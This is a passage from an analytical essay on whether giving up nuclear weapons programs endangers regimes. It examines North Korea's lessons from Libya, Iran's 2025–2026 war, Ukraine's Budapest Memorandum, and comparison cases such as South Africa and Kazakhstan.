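Evidence of private reactions is thin. A 2021 guest column in Daily NK, a news site about North Korea, says that North Koreans abroad often brought up Libya in conversation. One woman from Pyongyang who had grown up in Libya wept over what had happened to the people she knew there, and a diplomat who had worked in Africa called it "a real tragedy."

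The columnist, who writes under a pseudonym and strongly opposed the NATO campaign, presents these remarks as signs of how closely Pyongyang watched Libya. They show that the war upset some North Koreans, one of whom had lived in Libya as a child, but not that it changed the mind of anyone in charge of weapons policy. Outsiders who describe Kim's private fears have even less evidence. Zee News' *North Korea leader wants nuke deterrent as proof against downfall* reported that former Japanese defense minister Satoshi Morimoto said Kim was "very afraid" of dying like Saddam or Gaddafi, but Morimoto inferred this from Kim's behavior.

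The hardening of North Korea's terms is better evidence. In 2005 its officials still described a Korean Peninsula without nuclear weapons as the dying wish of Kim Il Sung, the state's founder, according to documents listed in Nautilus Institute's *Supporting Online Material*. That September North Korea agreed in a joint statement to abandon its nuclear weapons and programs. In 2012, after the Libyan war, it wrote its nuclear status into its constitution. Nautilus Institute's *Kim Jong Un's Nuclear Doctrine and Strategy* quotes Kim Jong Un as saying in March 2013 that nuclear weapons "guarantee peace, economic prosperity, and people's happy life."

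The timing only loosely fits the idea that Libya's fate hardened North Korea's position. In February 2012, less than a year after the NATO attack began, North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in return for food aid. The agreement collapsed within weeks over a rocket launch. At Singapore in 2018, Kim agreed to work toward denuclearization, which North Korea takes to cover the American nuclear weapons that protect US allies as well as its own. In Hanoi the following year, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon plants. His terms became hardest after that offer failed, more than seven years after Gaddafi's death.

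Too much else changed after 2011 for anyone to isolate Libya's effect. Kim Jong Un succeeded his father that December, the arsenal grew, and a 2024 treaty with Russia gave North Korea a powerful ally. The leadership most likely believes the lesson, but it already believed something similar before the events in Iraq and Libya. Libya's example probably influenced North Korea's decision to keep its weapons more than its decision to build them.

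### What the lesson does at home

The first 38 North analysis of the Libyan war, from March 2011, predicted that anyone in the North Korean elite who still favored trading away the weapons would now keep quiet, and that those who thought the military cost too much would "stand corrected." It offered no evidence that such people existed. If they did, Libya gave their opponents a strong argument, and arguing back would have been dangerous.

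North Korea's 2026 budget assigns 15.8 percent of state spending to defense, according to Kapoor, and the country has lived under heavy sanctions for years. The government uses the lesson to justify these burdens to the public and to credit the ruling family with keeping everyone safe. A January 2016 KCNA article praised Kim Jong Il for acquiring nuclear weapons and his son for adding to the achievement.

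After the test that month, the authorities held daily rallies in several provinces to "cement national unity," according to the Institute for Far Eastern Studies' *North Korea considers nuclear test a driving force of economic development* (2016). KCNA also published a statement in the name of farm workers that expressed pride in belonging to "a nuclear weapons state" and promised a bumper crop. More recently, Kim has brought his teenage daughter to weapons displays, which CNN interprets as a sign that the program will last into another generation.

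At home, North Korean state media present the lesson as one about foreign treachery and leave out the large protests that preceded the foreign attacks on Libya and Iran. North Korean officials would not want to suggest that people can rise against their rulers. 38 North found that when protests spread across Iran in late December 2025, North Korean newspapers quoted Iranian officials about foreign interference and gave few details of the protests themselves.

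The leadership may have drawn a second lesson, which it does not state publicly, that unrest can give foreigners a pretext to intervene. Moon (2026), in *Implications of the Iran War for Security on the Korean Peninsula*, expects Kim to tighten his control for this reason. Moon, a former adviser to a South Korean president, is inferring this from the outside, but it follows fairly directly from what happened to Gaddafi.

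### What the lesson does in negotiation

In talks, North Korea can cite the lesson to refuse to disarm first while still negotiating. Kim Kye Gwan said in 2018 that the two sides should solve problems "one at a time in a phased way." A phased deal suits a government that fears betrayal, because it can stop if the other side fails to deliver and still have most of its weapons, but it also suits a government that wants to collect rewards and never finish disarming. Davenport and Atlas call it a legitimate concern that Pyongyang is only buying time, and its preference for small steps doesn't show whether it is.

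The lesson also lowers the value of what Washington can offer. If security assurances are worthless, North Korea can demand sanctions relief or an end to military exercises instead. The ministry roughly followed this pattern in its April 2003 statements, first dismissing even the treaty it had been seeking and then offering to be flexible about talks if the United States changed its policy.

Some of North Korea's recent statements may have been meant for Russia and China. Analysts cited in *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify 'irreversible' nuclear status* (Park, 2026) said in June 2026 that North Korea was seeking the two countries' support to head off new pressure to disarm. Portraying its weapons as a defense against American aggression gives both governments a reason to stop asking North Korea to give them up.

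North Korea's current condition for talks is that the United States accept it as a nuclear power. Before the November 2026 Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he might meet Kim there. Edward Howell, an Oxford specialist on North Korea, said Pyongyang might respond, but only if it did not have to make nuclear concessions (Cole, *Trump touts Kim Jong-un meeting as he departs for Asia*, 2026). No meeting took place (Barua, *Trump discusses nuclear risks with Putin, Xi; Kim meeting 'at some point'*). In early December Trump was still trying to arrange one (CNN Indonesia, *Ngotot Mau Ketemu Kim Jong Un Lagi, Trump Siap Atur Ulang Jadwal*, 2026).

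### What a change of mind would look like

A government that sincerely believed the lesson would not begin by handing over its warheads, but it might agree to limit them, because 60 should deter an invasion about as well as 90. The first sign of flexibility would probably be an offer to stop making more.

Kim's offer in Hanoi was close to this. According to Croucher, Kim would have dismantled the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from the economic sanctions in five of the UN's eleven resolutions. Trump refused because he thought this amounted to lifting all the sanctions and because North Korea had other nuclear sites. The offer is consistent with sincere belief in the lesson, since Kim would have given up part of his production but kept every warhead as a deterrent. It is equally consistent with a plan to get rid of the sanctions and continue production elsewhere.

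Inspections could help show whether North Korea's leadership wants only to survive or wants more. Croucher proposes a freeze on making bomb material, with inspectors at Yongbyon and at Kangson, a second enrichment site they have never entered. North Korea would also declare its other sites and let inspectors check them. A leadership that wanted only to survive could accept this in return for enough sanctions relief, although it would worry, as Saddam did, that inspectors were collecting targets for American bombers. If North Korea refused even when the terms kept the arsenal's location secret, that would suggest its leadership wanted more than survival.

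Reducing the present arsenal would take a larger change of mind. North Korea would have to believe that something else could protect it, such as a Chinese or Russian promise to defend it. A government that believed this would probably repeal the 2022 law and stop teaching its people that the weapons are permanent. Both steps would embarrass Kim, who has tied his family's reputation to the bomb, so they would be more convincing evidence of a change than a friendly statement.

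Nothing like this is visible now. Kim has promised to expand the arsenal, which seems to rule out even a freeze. But his officials also sounded unwilling to compromise in April 2003 and in May 2018, days before they became more flexible, so their public statements are a poor guide to what they would accept. The expansion also doesn't prove that he wants more than survival. Moon writes that North Korea should have learned from Iran, among other things, that it could lose its leadership to a surprise attack. A government with that fear might want extra weapons so that some would survive.

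Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington whom Croucher quotes, objects that negotiating over limits would persuade Kim that his "nuclear ambitions have been vindicated." It probably would, but Kim told his parliament in March that events had already proved him right. The objection applies more strongly to governments that don't yet have a bomb and are watching how the United States treats one that does.

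## Iran and Ukraine: later cases added to the argument

People in many countries besides North Korea drew conclusions from Gaddafi's fall. In *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament*, Norman Cigar (2012), a former Pentagon analyst, collected reactions from the Middle East, South Asia and the former Soviet Union. Many commentators thought a country without nuclear weapons was more likely to face foreign intervention, especially if it had a domestic opposition for outsiders to support. Others concluded that their neighbors had become less likely to give up nuclear ambitions. Cigar expected these beliefs, whether or not they were correct, to make nuclear states more determined to keep their weapons and other states more likely to seek them.

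A writer in the Saudi press asked whether NATO would have dared to attack a nuclear-armed Libya, and called for a joint Arab strategy to acquire nuclear weapons. Israel's ambassador to Washington, Michael Oren, worried that the war in Libya might make Iran want a bomb more. A. Q. Khan, who had sold Libya its centrifuges, wrote in Newsweek that no nuclear-capable country had ever suffered aggression or occupation. He was wrong, since Argentina had occupied the Falklands, a British territory, in 1982, when Britain already had nuclear weapons.

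Almost all of Cigar's evidence comes from newspapers and broadcasts. He acknowledges that leaders rarely discuss such a sensitive subject openly, and assumes that commentary in countries with a controlled press matches official views. That assumption is reasonable for an editorial in a Gulf monarchy, but a columnist risks very little by recommending nuclear weapons. Cigar was also unsure whether any country would soon go beyond talk, and so far none has. The same nine countries have nuclear weapons today as when he wrote.

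### How Iran used the Libyan example

Gaddafi had advised Iran for years to follow his example and give up its nuclear program, and he was still doing so in 2008. According to Cigar, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi in March 2011 for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship after "empty threats" and telling the West to take it. Khamenei compared the West's rewards to candy given to a child. He said Iran had also faced threats and sanctions but had expanded its nuclear capacity every year.

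Khamenei seems to have added a second point to the North Korean argument, that surrender is dangerous because it humiliates a ruler in front of his own people. In the translation by Critical Threats, an American research project, he dwelt on how Libyans felt as they watched Gaddafi give in, and said their "hearts bled." Cigar found Libyan exiles and dissidents who had jeered at Gaddafi over the deal, including a former officer who taunted him for kneeling before Bush. But they had many other grievances, and there is little sign that anger about the deal brought crowds onto the streets of Benghazi.

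Khamenei later told a conference in Tehran that the Libyan people would have won without NATO, though perhaps not as soon, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Iranian leader condemns NATO interference in Libya*. If he meant this, he can hardly have thought that nuclear weapons would have saved Gaddafi, since they deter foreign air forces rather than rebels. But he may not have meant it, because Iran was presenting the Arab revolts as an "Islamic awakening," and crediting NATO with the victory would have undermined that claim.

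Four years later Iran did accept limits on its program, in a deal with the United States and five other powers. It got rid of about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and put roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage in return for sanctions relief. Unlike Libya, it kept its centrifuges in the country and continued to enrich uranium on a small scale. In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

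Libya came up again in April 2025, when Trump, back in office, opened new talks with Iran. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he could accept only a Libyan-style agreement, in which Americans would supervise the destruction of Iran's nuclear plants. Iranian officials insisted on keeping enrichment. Iran had accepted limits before and had been able to reverse them when the United States broke its side of the deal, an option Gaddafi lacked because he had kept nothing he could restart.

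### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States joined the attack on 22 June by bombing nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

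When the bombing began, Iran was much closer to a weapon than Libya had ever been. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the IAEA's estimate of the stockpile on 13 June as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. About 42 kilograms of it would be enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had material for roughly ten.

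The larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Khamenei and many of Iran's top officials and commanders (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). The attackers also hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

Iran's system of government survived the strikes, even though Israel alone flew 700 fighter sorties on the first day and both attackers had unprecedented intelligence about where the country's leaders were. Bennett concludes that Washington's threat to end Kim's regime in North Korea if he uses nuclear weapons is now harder to believe, because the United States failed to bring down a weaker government about which it had better intelligence.

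The outcome also bears on whether a government needs a nuclear weapon to survive, since Iran's had none and withstood an attack that killed its leader. Ground troops brought down Saddam, and rebels with air support brought down Gaddafi, but Iran's attackers relied mainly on air power. Iran's case may still not reassure a ruler, who presumably wants to survive himself as well as preserve his system of government.

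### Attacked for lacking a bomb, or for nearly having one?

Many commentators think Iran was vulnerable because it had no bomb. The political scientist Robert Kelly (2025) compared the June 2025 strikes with two other events. In 2017 Trump threatened nuclear-armed North Korea with "fire and fury" and then did nothing, and since 2022 Russia has used nuclear threats to limit Western help for Ukraine. Kelly argues that nuclear weapons proved irreplaceable in each case.

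The MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* faults Iran's decision to stop at nuclear latency. North Korea, by contrast, moved toward a working weapon with few such delays.

Others think Iran's nuclear progress brought on the attack. NK Insider's *When the U.S. steps in, North Korea listens and learns* argues that the prospect of an Iranian bomb worried the United States and its allies without deterring them. Before the strikes, the Stimson Center described an Iranian debate in which one participant warned that a Middle Eastern country openly seeking a bomb "will be targeted."

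In June 2025 the United States bombed three nuclear sites and then stopped, which supports this second view. The 2026 war fits it less well, because the attack was much larger even though Iran's main enrichment plants were already in ruins and it was further from a bomb than it had been for years. The missing uranium may still have worried Washington and Israel, but the campaign opened by killing Iran's head of state, so it probably had other aims as well.

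The two explanations are compatible, since a half-built program can provoke an attack that a finished bomb would deter. They point to different advice only for a government that is still some way from a bomb, because it could be attacked before it finishes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a government needs three more years and estimates the yearly chance of attack at 30 percent if it races to finish and 5 percent if it stops. Racing then carries about a 66 percent chance of being attacked before the bomb is ready. If it stopped, its cumulative risk would take about 21 years to reach that level. A government that thought an attack almost certain either way would choose differently.

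Differences other than nuclear weapons may also explain why the United States attacked Iran and not North Korea. The Toda Peace Institute agrees that North Korea's ability to strike American targets mattered, but adds that Trump was more restrained in his first term and that South Korea did not want war, whereas Israel did. RSIS (2026), from a Singapore research school, emphasizes pressure from Netanyahu and pro-Israel lobbying in Washington, and says no comparable ally or lobby pushes for regime change in North Korea. South Korea's reluctance is partly a result of deterrence, both nuclear and conventional, since North Korean artillery could hit Seoul long before North Korea had a bomb.

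Iran never surrendered its program, so the nearest test of the Iraq and Libya lesson is the 2015 deal. Nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants while it was keeping to the deal's limits. The attacks came after the United States had left the deal and Iran had accumulated far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed. Iran therefore seems to have been safer while it complied than afterward. But it could not stay safe just by complying, because a new American president was free to abandon his predecessor's agreement. This is the commitment problem again, though Iran had given up much less than Libya.

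American forces captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. His capture shows that a leader without nuclear weapons can be vulnerable to the United States, but it does not test the lesson about giving up weapons programs, because he had no nuclear weapons program to give up.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. It gave them an extendable 60-day period to reach a final deal on nuclear limits and sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. A columnist complained in Taipei Times' *The US’ Iran war forgot about nukes* (2026) that the nuclear question was then neglected as attention turned to reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf.

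Diplomacy picked up in November, when Trump said new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By early December the talks had stalled again. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the war's first weeks, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a Qatari television station on 6 December that "there is no trust." ABC News reported his complaint that whenever Iran had negotiated with the Americans, they had either started a war partway through or broken an agreement. The American withdrawal in 2018 and the attack two days before the scheduled talks in 2025 give him some grounds for this complaint. He added that Iran had not ruled out diplomacy.

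Inspectors have not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Reuters reported in November that Iran had also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared that year. The IAEA cannot establish how much of the enriched uranium remains or where it is. In 2003, Iraq could not prove that its weapons were gone. Unlike Iraq, Iran did have the material in question, but the uncertainty gives its enemies a similar argument for attacking.

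Calls for a bomb have come from increasingly senior people. In March 2026 a conservative commentator said on Iranian state television that the public wanted the country to build or acquire a nuclear weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that hard-liners, including members of the Revolutionary Guards, disagreed with political leaders about whether this was wise. Sharifi reported in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* that by October influential officials were openly arguing for a bomb.

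Khamenei had issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear weapons, and Sharifi thinks Khamenei's death weakened the political taboo even if the ruling remained valid. *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that Araghchi hinted in early December that Iran might change its nuclear doctrine. *अमेरिका-इजरायल पर ईरान का बड़ा आरोप* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Patrika, says he stated that Khamenei's fatwa no longer stands.

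These statements may be a bargaining tactic. Iranian officials have threatened to reconsider their country's membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) over more than two decades of talks, but Iran has never left it. A government that had secretly decided to build a bomb would also have good reason to keep quiet while American aircraft were still overhead. But the Iranians who want a bomb no longer need to cite Libya, since they can point to what happened to their own country.

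### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine, unlike Iraq, Libya or Iran, had finished nuclear weapons on its territory. The breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991 left about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It also left several thousand shorter-range weapons there, which Ukraine sent to Russia by May 1992.

Ukraine held the long-range warheads but could not launch them, because Moscow kept the codes. Ukraine might have gained control in time. Cigar considers it the only newly independent republic that could have sustained a nuclear force, because its factories had built some of the missiles. But Ukraine did not make warheads, which need regular maintenance, and its economy was collapsing. In 2011 the speaker of Ukraine's parliament, Volodymyr Lytvyn, defended the decision to disarm by saying that no country would have recognized a Ukraine that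 kept the weapons.

On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in which they promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defense;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- refrain from using nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear state;
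- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons;
- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

No country promised to send troops to defend Ukraine. The promise to go to the UN Security Council covered only aggression involving nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto any action the Council proposed. Ukraine received compensation, including fuel for its power reactors, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

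Some people in the region doubted the promises long before Russia broke them. In April 2011 Igor Berkut, who led a small Ukrainian nationalist party, said the guarantees existed on paper but "it is difficult to say what they are worth." The head of the security council in Belarus, which had received a similar memorandum, asked much the same question the day before the air strikes on Libya began. Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, had already called giving up the weapons "a major error" in 2010. Cigar himself recognizes that Libya's fate reinforced doubts that already existed.

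In early 2014, after protests drove Ukraine's president from office, Russia seized Crimea and backed armed separatists in the east. President Vladimir Putin suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed no binding documents. By that reasoning, any promise to a government would lapse when that government fell. In February 2022 Russia launched a full invasion and tried to take Kyiv. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and, especially after 2022, large supplies of weapons, but they did not fight, which they had never promised to do.

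Coats and others understandably mention Ukraine alongside Libya. Both countries gave up a nuclear capability in return for assurances, and states that had given those assurances later attacked them. Russia had even received Ukraine's warheads. Ukraine is the clearer example of a broken promise, because Russia violated written commitments that covered the kind of attack it carried out, while Libya's assurances were mostly spoken and none covered a revolt.

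But Ukraine's case is mainly about territory, while the lesson from Iraq and Libya is about governments losing power. In 2014 Russia wanted to take land and keep influence over Ukraine. In 2022 it also seems to have wanted a new government in Kyiv, but Ukraine's army stopped the advance and the government survived. Russia first attacked almost 20 years after the memorandum, so even if disarmament contributed to the invasion, it did not do so quickly.

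Nuclear weapons could have prevented the invasions only if Ukraine had been able to keep them and learn to use them. If it had tried in the 1990s, it would have lost Western aid and perhaps recognition, and it might have provoked Russia into acting before Ukraine gained control of the weapons. A working arsenal would probably have deterred the march on Kyiv, which threatened the state's existence. It might not have saved Crimea, which Russian soldiers without insignia took in a few weeks with little fighting. Putin could reasonably have guessed that Ukraine would not start a nuclear war over the peninsula.

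## What the cases together show about keeping or giving up weapons

Ukraine lost territory after it disarmed, but its government survived, unlike Saddam's and Gaddafi's. The table compares these three cases with Iran, North Korea, and five countries rarely mentioned by people who cite the Iraq and Libya lesson.

| Country | What it held | What it gave up | Pressure | Promises it received | What followed |
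|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Chemical and biological weapons, a wrecked nuclear program | The weapons in 1991, the biological program by late 1995 | Defeat in war, sanctions, inspections | An end to sanctions | US-led invasion and overthrow, 2003 |
| Libya, 2003 | Chemical weapons, parts of a nuclear program | The nuclear program and some of the chemical weapons | Sanctions, threat of force | Better relations, spoken assurances against regime change | Rewards by 2006; overthrow by rebels with NATO support, 2011 |
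| Iran, 2015 | Enriched uranium and centrifuges | About 98 percent of the uranium | Sanctions, threat of force | Sanctions relief | US withdrawal, 2018; attacks in 2025 and 2026; system of government intact |
| North Korea, 1994 | A reactor, perhaps plutonium for one or two bombs | Nothing permanently; it froze plutonium production until 2002 | Threat of sanctions and air strikes | Fuel oil, two power reactors, better relations | First nuclear test, 2006; no attack |
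| Ukraine, 1994 | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads | All of them | Diplomatic and economic | Assurances about force and borders, compensation | Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022; government intact |
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | 1,410 long-range Soviet warheads | All of them | Diplomatic and economic | The same assurances as Ukraine | No attack |
| Belarus, 1994 | 81 Soviet missiles with warheads | All of them | Diplomatic and economic | The same assurances as Ukraine | No attack |
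| South Africa, 1989 | Six bombs | All of them | Sanctions, mainly over apartheid | Nothing specific | No attack; election of a new government, 1994 |
| Argentina and Brazil, by 1991 | Uranium enrichment without full inspections | The option of building a bomb in secret | Limits on nuclear exports | Inspections of each other's plants | No attack |

### Testing the four premises

Both premises of the lesson are true. Iraq and Libya gave up their weapons under pressure, although neither had a nuclear bomb and both held something back. Outside powers then overthrew their governments, although Libyans did most of the fighting on the ground in their country. But outsiders do not usually overthrow the government of a country that disarms. Of the eight countries in the table that gave up all their nuclear weapons or their efforts to build them, outsiders overthrew the governments of two, attacked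 a third and left the other five alone.

A ruler with powerful enemies could reasonably reply that those five are irrelevant because nobody wanted to attack them. Only Iraq, Libya and Ukraine had much to fear from a stronger state, and stronger states eventually attacked all three. But hostile states also attacked countries that had not disarmed, as when Israel bombed unfinished programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

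The third premise is that keeping or finishing the weapons would have prevented the overthrow. Finishing them probably would have. No outside power has ever overthrown the government of a country with nuclear weapons, though only ten countries have built them and several of those would have been very hard to invade anyway. Keeping an unfinished program has a much worse record of preventing overthrow.

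North Korea's survival is also not entirely due to the bomb. Its government had already survived 53 years without an invasion between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006. The weapons also brought some danger, since the Toda Peace Institute suggests that Kim drew Trump's attention by pursuing missiles that could reach the United States.

The fourth premise, that other threatened governments are in a similar position, does not fit North Korea very well. According to an analysis in Israel Hayom, the Libyan war lasted seven months and cost the United States a few billion dollars, and no American service members died. Libya had a fragile government and could hardly strike back. North Korea has almost four times as many people and a well-entrenched regime, and could do enormous damage to its neighbors with conventional weapons alone. If so, North Korea without nuclear weapons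 would be safer than Libya was. The analysis recommends the 2015 Iran deal as a better precedent, but the United States has since withdrawn from the deal and Iran has been attacked twice, so Kim is unlikely to find it more reassuring than Libya's.

Outsiders promised to help Libya and Ukraine against threats other than the ones they later faced. Tony Blair assured Gaddafi in 2006 that Britain would come to Libya's aid if anyone used or threatened chemical or biological weapons against it, according to The Conversation's *What North Korea learned from Libya's decision to give up nuclear weapons*. That assurance was of little use to Gaddafi in 2011, just as the promise about nuclear aggression was of little use to Ukraine.

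### Countries that disarmed safely

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the program in 1993, about three years after he ordered the bombs destroyed (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*). He said the program's purpose had always been deterrence. According to the Los Angeles Times article *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, the government planned to tell the United States or another major power about the bombs in confidence if the situation in southern Africa became serious enough.

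The government had adopted this strategy in 1978 because it feared Soviet expansion in the region, according to NTI. By 1989 that fear had largely faded. Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from neighboring Angola, Namibia was about to become independent, and the Soviet Union was in decline. South Africa was also isolated from the world economy and stood to gain more from giving up the bombs than from keeping them.

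The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that de Klerk had never accepted the case for the weapons. He saw no use for them in border wars and found the idea of using them on neighboring countries appalling. The foundation has an interest in presenting him well, but the point about border wars is sound.

Many people have suspected that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black-led one. De Klerk denied this in 1993. Van Wyk and Möser (2019) attribute the decision to a combination of domestic and regional causes, with some influence from the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Whatever the causes, South Africa is a poor guide for a ruler like Kim. De Klerk's government disarmed safely partly because it was not trying to rule forever. He was starting reforms that would end his party's hold on power,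 and it lost the 1994 election.

Kazakhstan and Belarus make a better comparison, because they signed the same memorandum as Ukraine on the same day. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* says that the three countries together had more nuclear weapons on their soil than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan sent its last Soviet weapons to Russia by April 1995, and NTI records that the United States helped remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Kazakh plant. That was enough for roughly 20 bombs. Belarus gave up its last warheads in November 1996.

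Russia attacked only Ukraine, although Belarus and Kazakhstan had made the same concession in return for the same assurances. The three countries' relations with Moscow can explain the difference. Belarus and Kazakhstan remained Russian allies, while Ukraine moved toward the West. When mass unrest broke out in Belarus in 2020 and in Kazakhstan in January 2022, Russia helped both governments stay in power. Gaddafi had no such ally in 2011. According to NTI, Russia reportedly stationed shorter-range nuclear weapons in Belarus in 2023, after President Lukashenko had expressed regret over losing the Soviet ones.

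Argentina and Brazil were rivals whose military governments had worked on enriching uranium without full international inspections. Civilians took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Neither had finished a bomb, and both kept the ability to enrich uranium. Each country had most reason to worry about the other, and both made the same concession at the same time. No major power was trying to overthrow either government.

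Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction* contrasts South Africa, which disarmed by choice, with Libya, which disarmed under pressure, and suggests that coerced disarmament without security guarantees leads to trouble. But the states that coerce a government are usually the ones that might overthrow it, so comparing these two cases cannot show how much of the trouble comes from coercion and how much from those states' hostility.

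South Korea and Taiwan both sought nuclear weapons during the Cold War and stopped under heavy American pressure. They remained safe because the United States was also protecting them. Coercion therefore seems much less dangerous to a government when the state applying it wants that government to survive.

### The dangerous years before a bomb is finished

A government that decides to build nuclear weapons may be attacked before it has them. Israel has twice raided unfinished programs, destroying Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and a suspected reactor at Deir ez-Zor in Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive war and the spread of nuclear programs*, describes both raids as "bolt from the blue" attacks.

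Scholars disagree about how much the first raid achieved. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed an Iraqi bomb by much, partly because the reactor was not well equipped to produce plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but also led Saddam to start a secret weapons program where none had existed. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

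Neither raid endangered the government it targeted. Saddam ruled for another 22 years, and Syria did not retaliate. For a ruler who cares mainly about staying in power, losing a reactor is a tolerable risk. The danger is greater when an unfinished program, or the suspicion of one, becomes part of the case for a larger war, as it did in Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026.

Disarming did not prevent smaller strikes either. In January 1993, more than a year after Saddam ended the nuclear program, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors.

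The risk of a raid also depends on how fast a program is moving. Libya pursued a bomb for 33 years without being attacked for it, mainly because it made so little progress. The American air strikes of 1986 were a response to terrorism. But they showed that Libya could not rely on the Soviet Union, which had promised in 1981 to support it against foreign aggression, and *They Will Laugh at Us* describes how the nuclear work then went further underground.

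### How North Korea got through them

In *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, Miller and Narang (2018) report that ten of the roughly 30 countries that started nuclear weapons programs have succeeded. They call North Korea an outlier because most theories gave it little chance. Wealthier countries are more likely to get the bomb, and North Korea is one of the poorest. Jacques Hymans argued that dictators who rule through personal ties manage complex projects badly, and in 2012 he expected North Korea's program to continue at a "snail's pace" at best. In 2017, North Korea tested a weapon with a yield well above 100 kilotons.

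Braut-Hegghammer also blames personal rule in Iraq and Libya, but treats North Korea as an exception because it is a strong state. Miller and Narang find that strength debatable, since hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, and perhaps millions, starved in the 1990s.

The threat of attack did not stop North Korea's program either, although Kim Jong Il, then head of the armed forces, probably took it seriously. Defectors said that he spent much of March 1993 in a bunker.

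Miller and Narang offer several explanations:

- North Korea built its own plants. It chose a type of reactor that ran on natural uranium and did not need heavy water, and it copied British and Belgian designs from public information. Libya and Iraq relied more on imports.
- It hid its progress. Strong international pressure began only in the early 1990s, when it was already close to having bomb material.
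- It had protectors, first the Soviet Union and then China. Beijing disliked the program but feared a collapse on its border, so it resisted strong UN sanctions.

North Korea might already have had enough plutonium for several bombs when Washington confronted it over secret uranium enrichment in 2002. Miller and Narang think this helped deter an attack, along with the conventional threat to Seoul.

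The Agreed Framework of October 1994 placed the tightest limits on North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea froze its plutonium plants, and the United States promised fuel oil, help in acquiring two power reactors, and a gradual move to normal relations. Congress disliked the deal, and American deliveries ran late. Meanwhile, North Korea began a secret enrichment program with help from A. Q. Khan. George W. Bush's administration demanded tougher terms, and the agreement collapsed after the two countries clashed over enrichment in 2002. Miller and Narang blame both sides. North Korea had therefore seen a new American president turn against his predecessor's deal before the invasion of Iraq.

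Park and Kidron (2026) argue in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* that Israel stopped Iraq, Syria and so far Iran because it was willing to accept the consequences of war, and that North Korea got the bomb because South Korea was not. In their account, none of the three South Korean presidents who dealt with North Korea before its first nuclear test ever considered force an option.

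The main example is the crisis of June 1994, when South Korean President Kim Young-sam learned of an American plan to bomb the North Korean nuclear complex at Yongbyon. He summoned the US ambassador and then told President Clinton that by allowing a war he would be "committing a sin before history and the Korean people." In a 2009 radio interview, Kim said that 33 American destroyers and two aircraft carriers had been waiting for the order and that the United States would have attacked if he had not objected (Na (2009), in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*). But according to a leaked American cable, he had privately told a US diplomat the previous year that he regretted stopping the strike.

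Kim had reason to exaggerate his own role. Miller and Narang confirm that Washington seriously considered a strike, but they say the crisis ended when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and found the outline of a deal. Kim's role and Carter's visit may both have mattered.

The larger problem with Park and Kidron's argument is that attacking carried very different risks for Israel and South Korea. Nearly all of South Korea is within range of North Korean artillery and short-range missiles, and the two armies are four kilometers apart. Israel's targets in Iraq and Iran were much farther away, and it kept the Syrian raid secret to reduce the risk of retaliation. South Koreans also remembered the devastation of the 1950–53 war and hoped to reunite with the North.

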